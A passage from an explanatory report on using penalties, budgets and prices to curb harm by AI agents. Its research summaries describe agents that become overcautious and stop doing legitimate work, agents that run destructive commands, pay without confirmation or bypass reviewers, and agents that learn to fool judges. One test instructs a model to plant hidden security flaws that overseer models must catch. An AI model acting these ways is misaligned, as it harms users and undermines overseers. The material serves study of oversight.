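Some researchers tried to avoid listing harms at all by penalising large changes to the agent's surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2019. It penalises an action for putting desirable states out of the agent's reach, so breaking something costs more than moving it. In 2020 Turner and colleagues generalised the idea as attainable utility preservation. Overman and Bayati (2026) give its formula in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*:

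penalised reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(s, a₀).

Here s is the current situation, a is the action and a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. The designer chooses a set of extra goals, and Qᵢ is the best score the agent could still reach on goal i after the action. Suppose the agent could score 6 and 4 on two extra goals after doing nothing, but 6 and 1 after deleting a folder. The scores change by 3 in total, and dividing by 10 gives a penalty of 0.3. If deleting the folder earns 0.2 and λ is 1, the agent does better by leaving it alone. Gains in ability count as much as losses, which weakens any incentive to protect or manipulate a particular ability.

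Overman and Bayati list three drawbacks of the penalty. The designer must compute the best attainable score for every extra goal, has no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, and gets no guarantee about how often harm will occur. The penalty also works poorly for cumulative harm. After an agent sends one submission to the queue, it can still do practically everything it could do before, so the penalty is close to zero. The formula counts the volunteers' lost time only if one of the extra goals happens to depend on it.

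### Training to a harm budget

A penalty weight such as 0.05 means little to the person responsible for safety. In constrained training, that person instead sets a limit on average harm, and the training procedure finds the weight.

The best-known version for language models is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for responses that people are predicted to prefer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) summarises how Dai's version adds a second model that scores how harmful a response is. Training maximises the average reward r while the average harm score c has to stay at or below a budget d. The developer turns this into a single objective, the average of r − λ(c − d), and repeats three steps:

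1. Train the model for a while with the current λ.
2. Measure the average harm score of its new responses.
3. Replace λ with λ + η × (average harm − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size η is a small positive number.

λ rises when the model exceeds the budget, so harm weighs more heavily in the next round, and falls when the model stays under the budget.

The budget applies to the average because a stricter rule is too hard to train. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a limit on each response would have to hold for every response the model could give. But limiting the average does not limit the total. An agent that does one harmful thing per 100 episodes does 10 in a thousand episodes and 100,000 in ten million. The developer controls the rate, but operators decide how many episodes to run. A rate limit for each visitor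 has the same problem, because the total still grows with the number of visitors.

A model can also meet a harm budget by refusing every request. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, therefore sets a second budget for refusals, with its own λ. The program that scores the responses does not classify requests as harmful or harmless, because programs that do so flag too many innocent requests, and a reward based on their classifications would push the model towards refusing everything. Both budgets apply to the rates the scorer measures on training prompts, so neither covers harm that the scorer misses.

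### The penalty weight as a price

In the review queue, constrained training finds the Pigouvian charge if the developer sets the right budget. Suppose a single agent now acts for all 200 operators. Each has one draft a day, with the same values as before, and an episode is a whole day. Harm is the number of drafts submitted, and the budget is 50. The agent gains by sending every draft worth more than λ, which comes to 200 − 20λ drafts. With a step size of 0.02, and enough training in each round for the agent to adapt fully, λ moves like this:

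| Round | λ | Submissions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 200 |
| 2 | $3.00 | 140 |
| 3 | $4.80 | 104 |
| 4 | $5.88 | 82 |
| 5 | $6.53 | 69 |
| 10 | $7.42 | 52 |

The search settles at a λ of $7.50 and 50 submissions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that, in general, the best λ minimises a function whose slope is the budget minus the expected harm. Unless λ is zero, the search therefore ends where expected harm equals the budget. Economists call such a λ a shadow price. Here, permission to submit one more draft would be worth $7.50 to the agent.

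Nobody pays the $7.50, so the operators keep the $375 a day that the fee would have raised, and there is no money to compensate the volunteers. The net value is the same as with the fee.

Some developers also cap λ, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. With a cap of $6, the agent would send 80 drafts a day no matter how long training continued. The cap corresponds to the owner selling extra permits at a fixed price.

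After training to a budget, an agent behaves as if it faced a fee, even though the budget resembles a cap. The developer stops adjusting λ when training ends, and by then the agent has learned to send any draft worth more than $7.50. If busy and quiet days alternate as before, it sends 90 drafts on busy days and 10 on quiet ones. It meets its budget because it averages 50 drafts a day, but its net value averages $170 a day, the same as under the fee, compared with $250 under the cap.

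A better harm measure removes this fault. If the penalty equals the actual damage, 0.075Q² dollars, with λ = 1, another draft adds 0.15Q dollars to it. The agent then sends the best possible totals, 60 drafts on busy days and 40 on quiet ones. The developer has to know the damage formula, though. The agent also has to make all the submissions itself, because the damage from each depends on the others.

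### Penalties on single actions

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalises an agent's individual actions, whereas Safe RLHF scores a whole response. Its motivating example is an agent that makes phone calls for customers. The agent should not keep ringing someone who doesn't answer, or call outside business hours. Breaking such rules often makes success more likely, so an agent trained only on success learns to break them.

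In one method, a program with fixed rules checks each action. Breaking a rule subtracts λ from the reward for the text that produced the action, and following it earns a small credit. The agent still gets its reward for completing the task. The penalty also helps when tasks are too hard. The training method compares several attempts at one task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail, the model can learn from them only if some broke a rule and others didn't, because otherwise their scores tie.

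Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands on a computer set up for each task. They penalized destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or a database, and averaged results over five training runs of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

| | Success and penalty | Success only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
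| Productive commands per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The penalty cut violations almost sixfold, and the agent issued more useful commands than before, so it had not just stopped working. The difference in tasks solved is well within the variation between runs. But both versions failed about nine tasks in ten, which left little room for the penalty to lower the success rate. Li and Shi acknowledge that they have not yet tested a capable model. On simpler customer-service and system-administration tasks, which their models could solve, the penalty almost eliminated violations and success stayed high. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li and Shi's direction, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

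### Too much caution and bad measures

Li and Shi also report cases in which penalties failed. In one experiment they trained a larger model to prove theorems, with a penalty for each faulty step and no reward for finishing. The model stopped attempting steps, and its success rate fell to zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for progress prevented this in only one of three runs. In simulated airline customer service, a general rule about confirming before acting had a similar effect, and the agent stopped making risky bookings. The $30 fee that would empty the review queue is an example of the same problem outside training. Rules drawn from the airline's own policy avoided this problem, but the agent still did no better on average than one trained on success alone.

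A fixed rule can detect that an agent has deleted a database, but deciding whether a submission wastes a volunteer's time takes judgement, and a developer would probably need another model to do it. Li and Shi tested using the model being trained as the judge. On customer-service tasks, training with a fixed rule led to 0.38 violations per episode and 33% success. The model judge detected every violation the rule did, but training with it led to 0.94 violations per episode and no successes. They warn that agents learn to fool such judges, but they attribute this failure to false alarms, which made up about 6% of the violations the judge flagged.

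An agent can also game a penalty on the number of submissions by combining five reports into one long one. The count falls by 80%, but the volunteers have just as much to read. Combining reports would also reduce the total charged under a fee per submission. However, the queue's owner would soon notice the long submissions and could start charging by length the next day, whereas to change the penalty, the developer would have to retrain the model and persuade operators to switch to the new version.

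### Unfamiliar tools

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested whether a model applies a trained habit to things it hasn't seen. They used a simulated office where agents handle email, calendars and task lists. They classed an action as destructive if it couldn't be undone, such as sending an email, and required the agent to get the user's confirmation first. Qwen3-4B took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks, and none after training on correct examples.

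In 547 online-shop tasks with tools the model had never seen, the original version paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times. Versions trained on the office examples did so 24 to 37 times, although they completed more tasks. They paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying something. Training had apparently tied the habit of asking to the names of the office tools.

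Kovalenko and Redchych also trained the model to avoid specific mistakes. They used 7,580 pairs of a good and a bad next step and tried three methods that make the bad step less likely. These penalties apply directly to the model's text instead of to a reward, but they serve the same purpose. A control version received the same amount of extra training, but only on good examples.

| Extra training | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive actions |
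|---|---|---|
| Good examples only (control) | 83.7% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood training | 62.9% | 16 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 71.3% | 16 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 67.1% | 5 |

The paper's conclusion that the negative examples added nothing holds for success but not for unconfirmed actions, which all three methods reduced, the last from 24 to 5. But that method completed about 91 fewer tasks than the control to avoid 19 unconfirmed actions, a trade that a shop could justify only if each mistake was very expensive.

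Penalties also suppressed harmless behaviour that resembled the mistakes. One penalised mistake was making several calls where one would do. After unlikelihood training, success at putting several products in a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

Teaching a model when to decline also had unpredictable effects. In some training examples, the tool a request needed was missing and the right answer was to say so. Adding these examples raised Qwen3-4B's unconfirmed actions in the shop from 24 to 42. Another small model, Falcon3-3B, went from about six tool calls per shop task to one per hundred tasks. It committed no safety violations, which would make it the safest model in the study by harm count alone, but its success rate halved to 17%.

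### A penalty in the prompt

An agent's instructions can also include a penalty. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put two agents to work in a shared code repository. One agent's task required changing a file that the other owned, and such changes were supposed to go through a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, the owner often made the change itself, which the researchers call a favour. Nobody had told the agents to help each other, and they shared no reward.

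To test the penalty, the researchers ran 200 tasks with the model GPT-6-Luna. In each task, the obvious change broke the service of a third team that had no agent in the conversation, but a safe alternative existed. In the penalty condition, the instructions said that every agent would lose 10 points for each of the absent team's tests that failed, and before each task the agents saw a record of the points lost so far. Because the penalty was applied through instructions rather than in training, the model's parameters stayed the same, and an operator could remove the penalty by deleting a few sentences.

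They also tried an automatic check outside the agents. After each task, it reported any broken tests and who had edited the files that caused the failure. A more detailed version identified the exact change. The check blocked nothing and deducted nothing. Choudhury and colleagues give percentages, which work out as these counts:

| Condition | Favours in 200 tasks | Harmful favours | Safe favours |
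|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or check | 155 (77.5%) | 68 (43.9% of favours) | 87 |
| Penalty in the prompt | 141 (70.5%) | 34 (24.1%) | 107 |
| Check, basic report | 165 (82.5%) | 42 (25.5%) | 123 |
| Check, exact cause | 174 (87.0%) | 36 (20.7%) | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. With the check that named the exact cause, the agents did two more harmful favours in 200 tasks than under the penalty, which is too small a difference to rank the two methods. They also did 31 more safe favours, so a smaller share of their favours was harmful. The agent that needed the change completed 83.5% of its tasks with the check, compared with 70.5% under the penalty.

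The penalty sometimes made agents too cautious. In one task, an agent without the penalty safely extended how long a single service kept its logs. With the penalty, the agent in the same role said it had no objection to the change but didn't make it, and the other agent kept asking the absent reviewer. In other tasks, the penalty led agents to help more safely. For instance, one agent added a separate setting for the service that needed a higher limit instead of raising the limit for every service.

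The most effective control in the study was a reviewer who was always available. In a separate comparison of 100 tasks per condition, agents with this reviewer did no favours, and the agent that needed changes completed 93% of its tasks, compared with 54% when the reviewer left after two warm-up tasks. The reviewer was a program that answered every request and approved only safe changes, so it didn't struggle to keep up as the volunteers did. Both the penalty and the check also relied on tests of the absent team's service, so harm that no test covered would have gone unpenalised and unreported.

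### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati keep the penalty from attainable utility preservation but apply it after training, and they change λ as the agent works. At each step the agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score. A panel of overseers, which can be smaller models, scores the same actions. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a safe baseline action. The software picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty, observes the loss, which is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't, and then sets

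new λ = λ + η × (loss − α),

where α is the rate of harm the operator will accept. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to undo the effect of a harmful one, so λ can hold steady only if about one action in 20 does harm.

The method comes with a guarantee. After n actions, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

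where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the agent always takes the baseline action. If λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 3 and η is 0.3, the excess over the target is at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.37 after 3,000. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

In one test, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three fixes, using different amounts of effort, for each of 300 real software problems. On about half the problems, the researchers instructed it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten overseers running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each fix, and each overseer saw only four other files from the project. The least thorough fix served as the baseline.

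| Rule | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The measured rates stayed close to the targets or below them, but at a target of 5%, the agent solved half as many problems as it did without a penalty. Performance fell less in a text adventure game with moral choices. With a target of 10%, violations fell from 21.5% of steps to 10.9%, and the average score fell from 54 to 49, a drop smaller than the variation between runs.

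Because λ keeps adjusting, this method can respond to changes that a finished model can't, such as a new kind of task, but it depends on somebody observing the harm. If half of the harmful actions go unnoticed, the rule holds the observed rate at 5% while the true rate is about 10%. Overman and Bayati add that the method suits frequent harm better than rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after harm has occurred, and that some settings have no obviously safe baseline. The review queue has one, because an agent can always hold a submission back. But the volunteers would have to report the harm from each submission to whoever runs the agent's software, and an operator who gains from every submission has little reason to ask them.

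## Harm that depends on what other agents do

A developer who trains an agent for the review queue will probably simulate one agent at a time. The simulated queue is empty, so the agent's single submission does only 7.5 cents of damage. With a penalty weight of 1, the agent learns to send any submission worth more than 7.5 cents. When 200 operators start using the agent, 198 of them have a submission worth more than that. The damage is about $2,940 a day and the net value is about −$1,940, only $60 better than with no penalty.

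The developer measured the harm correctly, but for a day with an otherwise empty queue. With Q submissions waiting, the last one adds about 0.15Q dollars of damage, or 2Q times the damage of a lone submission. At the best total of 50 submissions a day, that is 100 times as much, so the right penalty weight is 100. That weight would deduct $7.50 per submission and bring the total to 50. But an agent that trains alone never encounters other agents' submissions, so no number of training episodes can reveal the right weight, and the information about other agents has to come from somewhere else.

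### A weight based on a forecast

The simplest repair is to forecast how many agents will use the queue and set the weight accordingly. Suppose the developer forecasts 200 operators and trains the agent with a weight of 100. The forecast is correct at release, but agents then become cheaper and more operators join, with submissions still worth between $0 and $10. A quarter of operators still have a submission worth more than $7.50, so the total grows with the number of operators.

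| Operators | Submissions with a trained penalty of $7.50 | Net value | Net value with 50 tradable permits | Best possible net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | $172 | $188 | $200 |
| 200 | 50 | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| 400 | 100 | $125 | $281 | $286 |
| 800 | 200 | −$1,250 | $297 | $308 |

The right penalty for 800 operators is $9.23, but the agent learned $7.50. This small error causes a large loss because 138 operators have submissions worth between those two amounts. The permits work much better, even though their number is also out of date, because they cap total submissions no matter how many people want to submit.

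### Training agents in groups

The developer could instead simulate a whole day with 200 agents and score them together. The result depends on how the developer divides the damage among them. If each agent keeps the full value of its own submission and bears a two-hundredth of the total damage, 197 agents still submit, just as when the operators suffered the damage themselves.

Giving every agent the whole group's net value as its reward corrects the incentive but makes learning slow. Early in training, the other 199 agents might each submit about half the time, at random. Their choices would then typically shift the day's damage by about $105, while one agent's own submission adds about $15. An agent would need hundreds of simulated days to learn whether it should submit.

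A difference reward removes this noise. Each agent's reward is the group's total with that agent's action minus the total without it, so what the others did cancels out. With 200 submissions in the queue, an agent that submits loses $29.93 for the damage it adds. This deduction shrinks as other agents drop out, reaching $7.43 at 50 submissions. The group therefore settles at about 50, and the developer doesn't have to work out the right penalty in advance. If all the agents responded fully and at once, the queue would swing between full and empty, as it did with a fee reset every morning, but learning in small steps avoids this.

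The baseline is again the same day without the agent, but the simulation must now include the other 199 agents. If no damage formula exists, the developer has to rerun each simulated day 200 times, once without each agent.

The agent's behaviour still stops adapting when training ends. If it can't see the queue, it has learned to submit anything worth more than about $7.50, and with 800 operators the total is again 200 submissions. Training on days with different numbers of operators helps somewhat. Suppose half the simulated days have 200 operators and half 800. The best single rule is then to submit only what is worth more than $9.11. This gives 18 submissions on small days and 71 on large ones, with an average net value of $223, compared with $273 for 50 tradable permits. To do better, the agent would have to see how long the queue is.

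### Learning the tax

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, trained a separate program, which they call the tax planner, to set the penalties. The planner observes the state of a game and every agent's action. At each step it takes part of each agent's reward as tax and returns the pooled revenue as allowances. The planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, and it is also trained to keep taxes and allowances in balance. Each agent learns from what it has left after tax.

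One of their games has a door that opens only if enough agents pull a lever. Pulling it costs an agent 1 point, and leaving through the door earns 10. Agents that learn only from their own rewards wait for another agent to pull the lever. With the planner, groups of two and three agents learned to finish in a single move and earn the highest totals the rules allow (9 points for two agents and 8 for three).

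In a second game, agents collect apples that grow only if someone clears waste from the water, and clearing waste earns nothing. In one run with five agents, two only harvested, one only cleaned and two did both. The planner taxed the harvesters heavily and gave the cleaner a large allowance.

Hua and colleagues define the ideal tax as the group's total when every agent acts to maximize it, minus the total when one agent acts as it likes and the others don't change what they do. Their formula adds this loss to the agent's reward, which would encourage harm, so the loss must be subtracted instead. In the queue, the loss would also have to exclude the agent's own gain, because its reward already includes that. Otherwise an agent would submit anything worth more than about $3.80. The planner searches for tax rates that raise the total instead of calculating the formula, so the experimental results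 do not depend on these details.

The largest of these groups had five agents. The planner also has to see what every agent does and be able to change every agent's reward, which is possible in a laboratory but not when competing companies train the agents.

A subsidy can have the same effect on a learner as a tax. In an experiment in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), an agent moves along a line towards a goal, and its fastest action creates pollution that builds up and harms someone else. The agent ignored the pollution until the researchers introduced a simple subsidy. It then often took a detour early in the episode that reduced the pollution. In the review queue, paying $7.50 to every agent that held back would also bring the total to 50, but it would cost $1,125 a day and attract new agents that signed up only to collect the payment.

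### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

Another fix is to train the agent to ask what would happen if everyone acted as it is about to, which philosophers and psychologists call universalisation. In the queue, the answer depends on how the agent describes its action.

| Rule that all 200 agents follow | Submissions a day | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Submit whenever it is worth anything | 200 | −$2,000 |
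| Never submit | 0 | $0 |
| Take turns, one day in six | 33 | $83 |
| Submit only what is worth more than $7.50 | 50 | $250 |

An agent that considers only the first two rules will never submit, and the operators will get nothing from the queue. To find the last rule, the agent must know how many agents there are, what their submissions are worth and how the damage grows. Universalisation helps an agent use this information but does not provide it.

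The best-known test of the idea with language models uses the GovSim simulations mentioned earlier, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The agents can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, indefinitely, but the fishery collapses if the stock drops below 5 tons. The pasture and river versions use the same arithmetic.

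GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested, with its groups sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 46.7% of runs and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, while most of the others never did. Without the monthly conversation, the four most successful models overused the resource by 22% more. Adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare cut the survival rate of GPT-4o's groups to 33.3%.

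Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. The sentence gave the safe amount for the current stock, so the agents didn't have to calculate it. The groups lasted four months longer on average. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the hint out of its own version of GovSim because the hint gives agents the reasoning the researchers want to test. The result shows that models will heed a limit when they are given one, and the owner of a real resource could post the current limit.

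Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiment in a few runs and got similar results. GPT-4o-mini exhausted the lake in the first month without the hint and lasted all 12 months with it. DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months either way, while two older Llama models failed in the first month even with the hint. After the first month's conversation, one GPT-4o-mini agent grouped with four DeepSeek-V3 agents learned from them to limit its catch. A group of three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents exhausted the lake before conversation could help.

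### Newer models and more reasoning

Experiments with 2025 and 2026 models suggest that the problem remains. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. Even when the lake could easily feed everyone, all the agents avoided starvation for all 12 rounds in only 21 of 40 runs.

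Rehm then let the agents write their own laws as short programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. The agents most often proposed catch limits. When there were enough fish for everyone, the success rate rose from 52.5% to 75%, although the gain was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. When the lake could only just feed five agents, the laws did not change the success rate. Because the software enforced the laws they passed, the agents had in effect built an environment-side limit.

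The agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the shared reserve as long as demand did not exceed the fastest rate at which it could refill. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents' early requests averaged 21% above it, and within five to seven rounds the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest. The researchers calculated that even purely selfish agents would have preserved the reserve, to protect their own future supply, if they had valued each round only 5% less than the one before.

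In some games, models that reason at length cooperate less than models that don't. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a single-round game in groups of four. The researchers doubled whatever the players contributed and split it equally, so each dollar contributed paid 50 cents to every player, including the giver. When the model reasoned in five or six steps, it cooperated about 60% less often. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models also contributed less than ordinary ones in games where players could join a group that punished free-riders.

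Extended reasoning did help in Rehm's hardest game, where the lake could not feed all five agents. Agents that could vote on laws succeeded in 27.5% of runs with extended reasoning and 2.5% without it. All 11 successful groups passed laws removing some of their members so that the rest could eat.

These results are consistent if reasoning makes models better at finding what is in their interest. A player gains by keeping the money in a single-round game, but by reducing demand in a fishery that has to last 12 rounds. In the review queue, volunteers bear the damage, so a model that reasons more about its operator's interest would probably submit more, unless its objective includes a price for the damage.

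### A price that the agent learns to weigh

A price that changes with activity can give agents the missing information. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with an example from Pigou. Two roads lead to the same place. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, since it is never slower, and everyone spends an hour. The average time is x² + (1 − x), which reaches its minimum of 45 minutes at x = ½. A toll on the second road equal to x, the congestion that one more driver adds, makes it feel like 2x hours. Drivers then divide equally between the roads without any of them calculating the best split. For a learning agent, the toll is a change to its reward.

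An agent for the review queue could learn to respond to such a price. In each training episode, the developer would post a different fee between nothing and $10 and deduct it from the agent's reward if the agent submitted. The agent would learn to submit only what is worth more than the fee. The developer doesn't need to simulate other agents or measure harm, because the owner of the real queue measures the harm and sets the fee. If 800 operators turn up, the owner raises the fee to $9.23, and the agent responds correctly without retraining. This training doesn't restrain the agent where nobody posts a fee.

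Even if the agents ignore the fee, their operators can respond to it. Suppose all 200 agents submit at $7.50 each. The operators pay $1,500 a day for submissions worth $1,000, and those who lose money switch their agents off. This works well if each operator's submissions are always worth about the same, because the operator can then decide from a single bill.

A submission fee works badly if agents ignore it and the value of a submission changes from day to day. Suppose each operator's submission is worth a random amount between nothing and $10. An agent that submits every day loses $2.50 a day on average, so its operator turns it off and the queue stays empty. If the agents compare each submission's value with the fee, about 50 submit each day and the net value is close to $250. An operator can't make that comparison without checking every submission, so the agent has to do it.

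### What models will pay to avoid harm

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models weigh the resources needed to avoid harm against the harm itself. A model plays a game in which it drives two tractors to harvest corn. When something blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model chooses whether to drive over it, swerve or leave the pasture. There is no penalty for driving over an animal or a hay bale. Swerving usually uses 2 of about 208 units of fuel, and leaving the pasture uses more. Driving over a rock uses 10 units and damages the tractor. A new instance of the model makes each decision, with no memory of earlier ones.

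The researchers used two sets of instructions. One said that the drivers' score depended on the harvest, teamwork and their "morality", a term it didn't define. The other left out morality, and neither mentioned animals. Each model played 30 games under each set.

| Model | Animals driven over, morality scored | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
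| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The last two models don't have a reasoning mode. With reasoning switched off, Claude Haiku 4.5 also drove over 94.3% of the animals, even when the instructions mentioned morality. A ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8% of the animals with morality scored, but its reasoning was effectively off in the other condition, so its results in the two conditions can't be compared.

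The models avoided practically every rock, so they understood the controls and responded to a stated penalty. How they treated the animals depended mostly on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers said that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, Haiku's rate of harming them fell from 7.5% to 0.4% and Sonnet's from 19% to 0.6%. But adding four bullet points about how to drive the tractor, which didn't mention animals, raised Gemini's rate from about 4% to 39%.

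Brazilek and colleagues also varied the price of swerving. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when swerving cost 1 unit and 38.7% when it cost 8. Between 2 and 8 units, a 1% higher price raised the share it drove over by about half a percent. Four of the six models tested responded measurably to the price, but most responded weakly. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% of the animals at the highest price. Fuel never ran out, so the models had little to lose by swerving. A tighter supply might have produced a stronger response.

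In this experiment, models used extra fuel to avoid harm, whereas a fee on the queue would charge agents for causing it. The rocks are closer to such a fee, because hitting one used five times as much fuel as swerving usually did. Even the worst model hit only 1% of the rocks, though the damage to the tractor may also have contributed to this. Charging fuel for hitting an animal would be a more direct test, but no version of the game did this.

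Drivers in the game could also take corn from a neighbour's field, with no warning or prompt to consider whether they should. Every model took some, and the morality instruction made no significant difference. A fee for submissions should therefore probably appear when the agent decides whether to submit, since a general instruction about burdening the queue could easily have no effect.

### Stated budgets

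Operators often give agents a budget instead of pricing each action. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling an agent its budget makes any difference. Two open models repaired faulty programs in 5,835 runs. The main comparison had 544 runs in each condition and a budget of 1,532 tokens.

| Condition | Tokens used per run | Programs repaired |
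|---|---|---|
| No budget | 10,088 | 73.5% |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 9,281 | 76.5% |
| Budget enforced but not stated | 630 | 53.5% |
| Budget enforced, unrelated sentence added | 602 | 60.7% |
| Budget stated and enforced | 609 | 57.9% |

Agents that knew about a token budget but could exceed it used six times the allowance, only 8% less than agents with no budget. Stating an enforced budget worked no better than adding an unrelated sentence of the same length, and a running count of the tokens left didn't noticeably help either. Neither model was near the frontier, so stronger ones may respond better, but in this experiment only enforcement kept token use down.

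Larger models have trouble predicting what they will spend. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed partly finished tasks to five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked how much more budget each task needed. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models guessed too low more often than too high. On tasks that would fail, they still usually rated success as possible after using 60% of the budget. An agent that expects to make three paid requests but makes thirty has underestimated the total fee, even if it weighs the price of each request correctly.

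The bill may not reach the operator in time to correct this. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. Typically an agent kept retrying something that cost a few cents, and nothing limited the total, which could reach thousands of dollars before anyone noticed. Khan searched for overruns, so the collection doesn't show how common they are. But it shows that a charge can go unnoticed for some time even when the operator pays it in full.

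Training can improve agents' judgement of budgets. Lin and colleagues taught a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to recognise whether it could finish a task with the budget left, and its accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting how much it would need was harder, and even after further reinforcement learning the true figure fell within the model's predicted range at most 47% of the time. Stopping runs when an agent judged its task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

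## Many developers and open-weight models

In most of the examples so far, the same penalty applied to every agent in the review queue. But operators can choose among many developers' models, and some will have been trained without one.

### When some agents carry no penalty

Suppose 160 of the 200 agents have learned a $7.50 penalty for each submission, and the other 40 run on a model whose developer never added one. Submission values are distributed the same way in both groups. Only a quarter of the penalised agents have a submission worth more than $7.50, so that group sends 40. The unpenalised agents send all 40 of theirs. The volunteers therefore receive 80 submissions, instead of the 50 they would receive if all 200 agents had learned the penalty.

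| Agents with the penalty | Submissions a day | Damage | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | $188 | $250 |
| 90% | 65 | $317 | $177 |
| 80% | 80 | $480 | $70 |
| 50% | 125 | $1,172 | −$453 |
| None | 200 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |

The net value reaches zero when about a quarter of the agents carry no penalty.

If 100 more unpenalised agents then join, 180 submissions arrive. The table compares this with the results of two outside limits on the same 300 agents, assuming that the newcomers' values are spread like everyone else's and that the fee replaces the penalty.

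| Limit | Submissions a day | Damage | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.50 penalty in 160 of the 300 agents | 180 | $2,430 | −$1,380 |
| $7.50 fee for everyone | 75 | $422 | $234 |
| 50 tradable permits for everyone | 50 | $188 | $271 |

The best fee for 300 agents is $8.18, so a fee of $7.50 lets in too many. It still does far better than the training penalty because the newcomers have to pay it too.

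Combining a fee with a penalty can count the same harm twice. If the 160 penalised agents subtract both amounts, they send only submissions worth more than $15, and they have none. The queue then receives 35 submissions, all from agents without a penalty. To avoid this, a careful developer would have to train its agents to drop the penalty wherever a fee already covers the harm.

Careful developers could try to compensate for the others by raising their own penalty. With 40 unpenalised submissions in the queue, the best penalty for the other 160 agents is $8.82. Total submissions fall from 80 to 59, and the net value rises from $70 to about $118. With 140 unpenalised submissions, one more does $21 of damage, so the careful agents should send nothing, and the queue would still lose $770 a day.

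Restraint by some agents can also lead others to submit more. Suppose there are 100 careful and 100 careless agents, and each submission in the queue lowers the value of sending another by 2.5 cents because operators dislike waiting. Without penalties, each group sends about 67. When the careful group adopts the $7.50 penalty, it sends only about 4, but the careless group sends 79 because the queue is shorter. That increase offsets about a fifth of the careful group's reduction.

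### How careful developers lose customers

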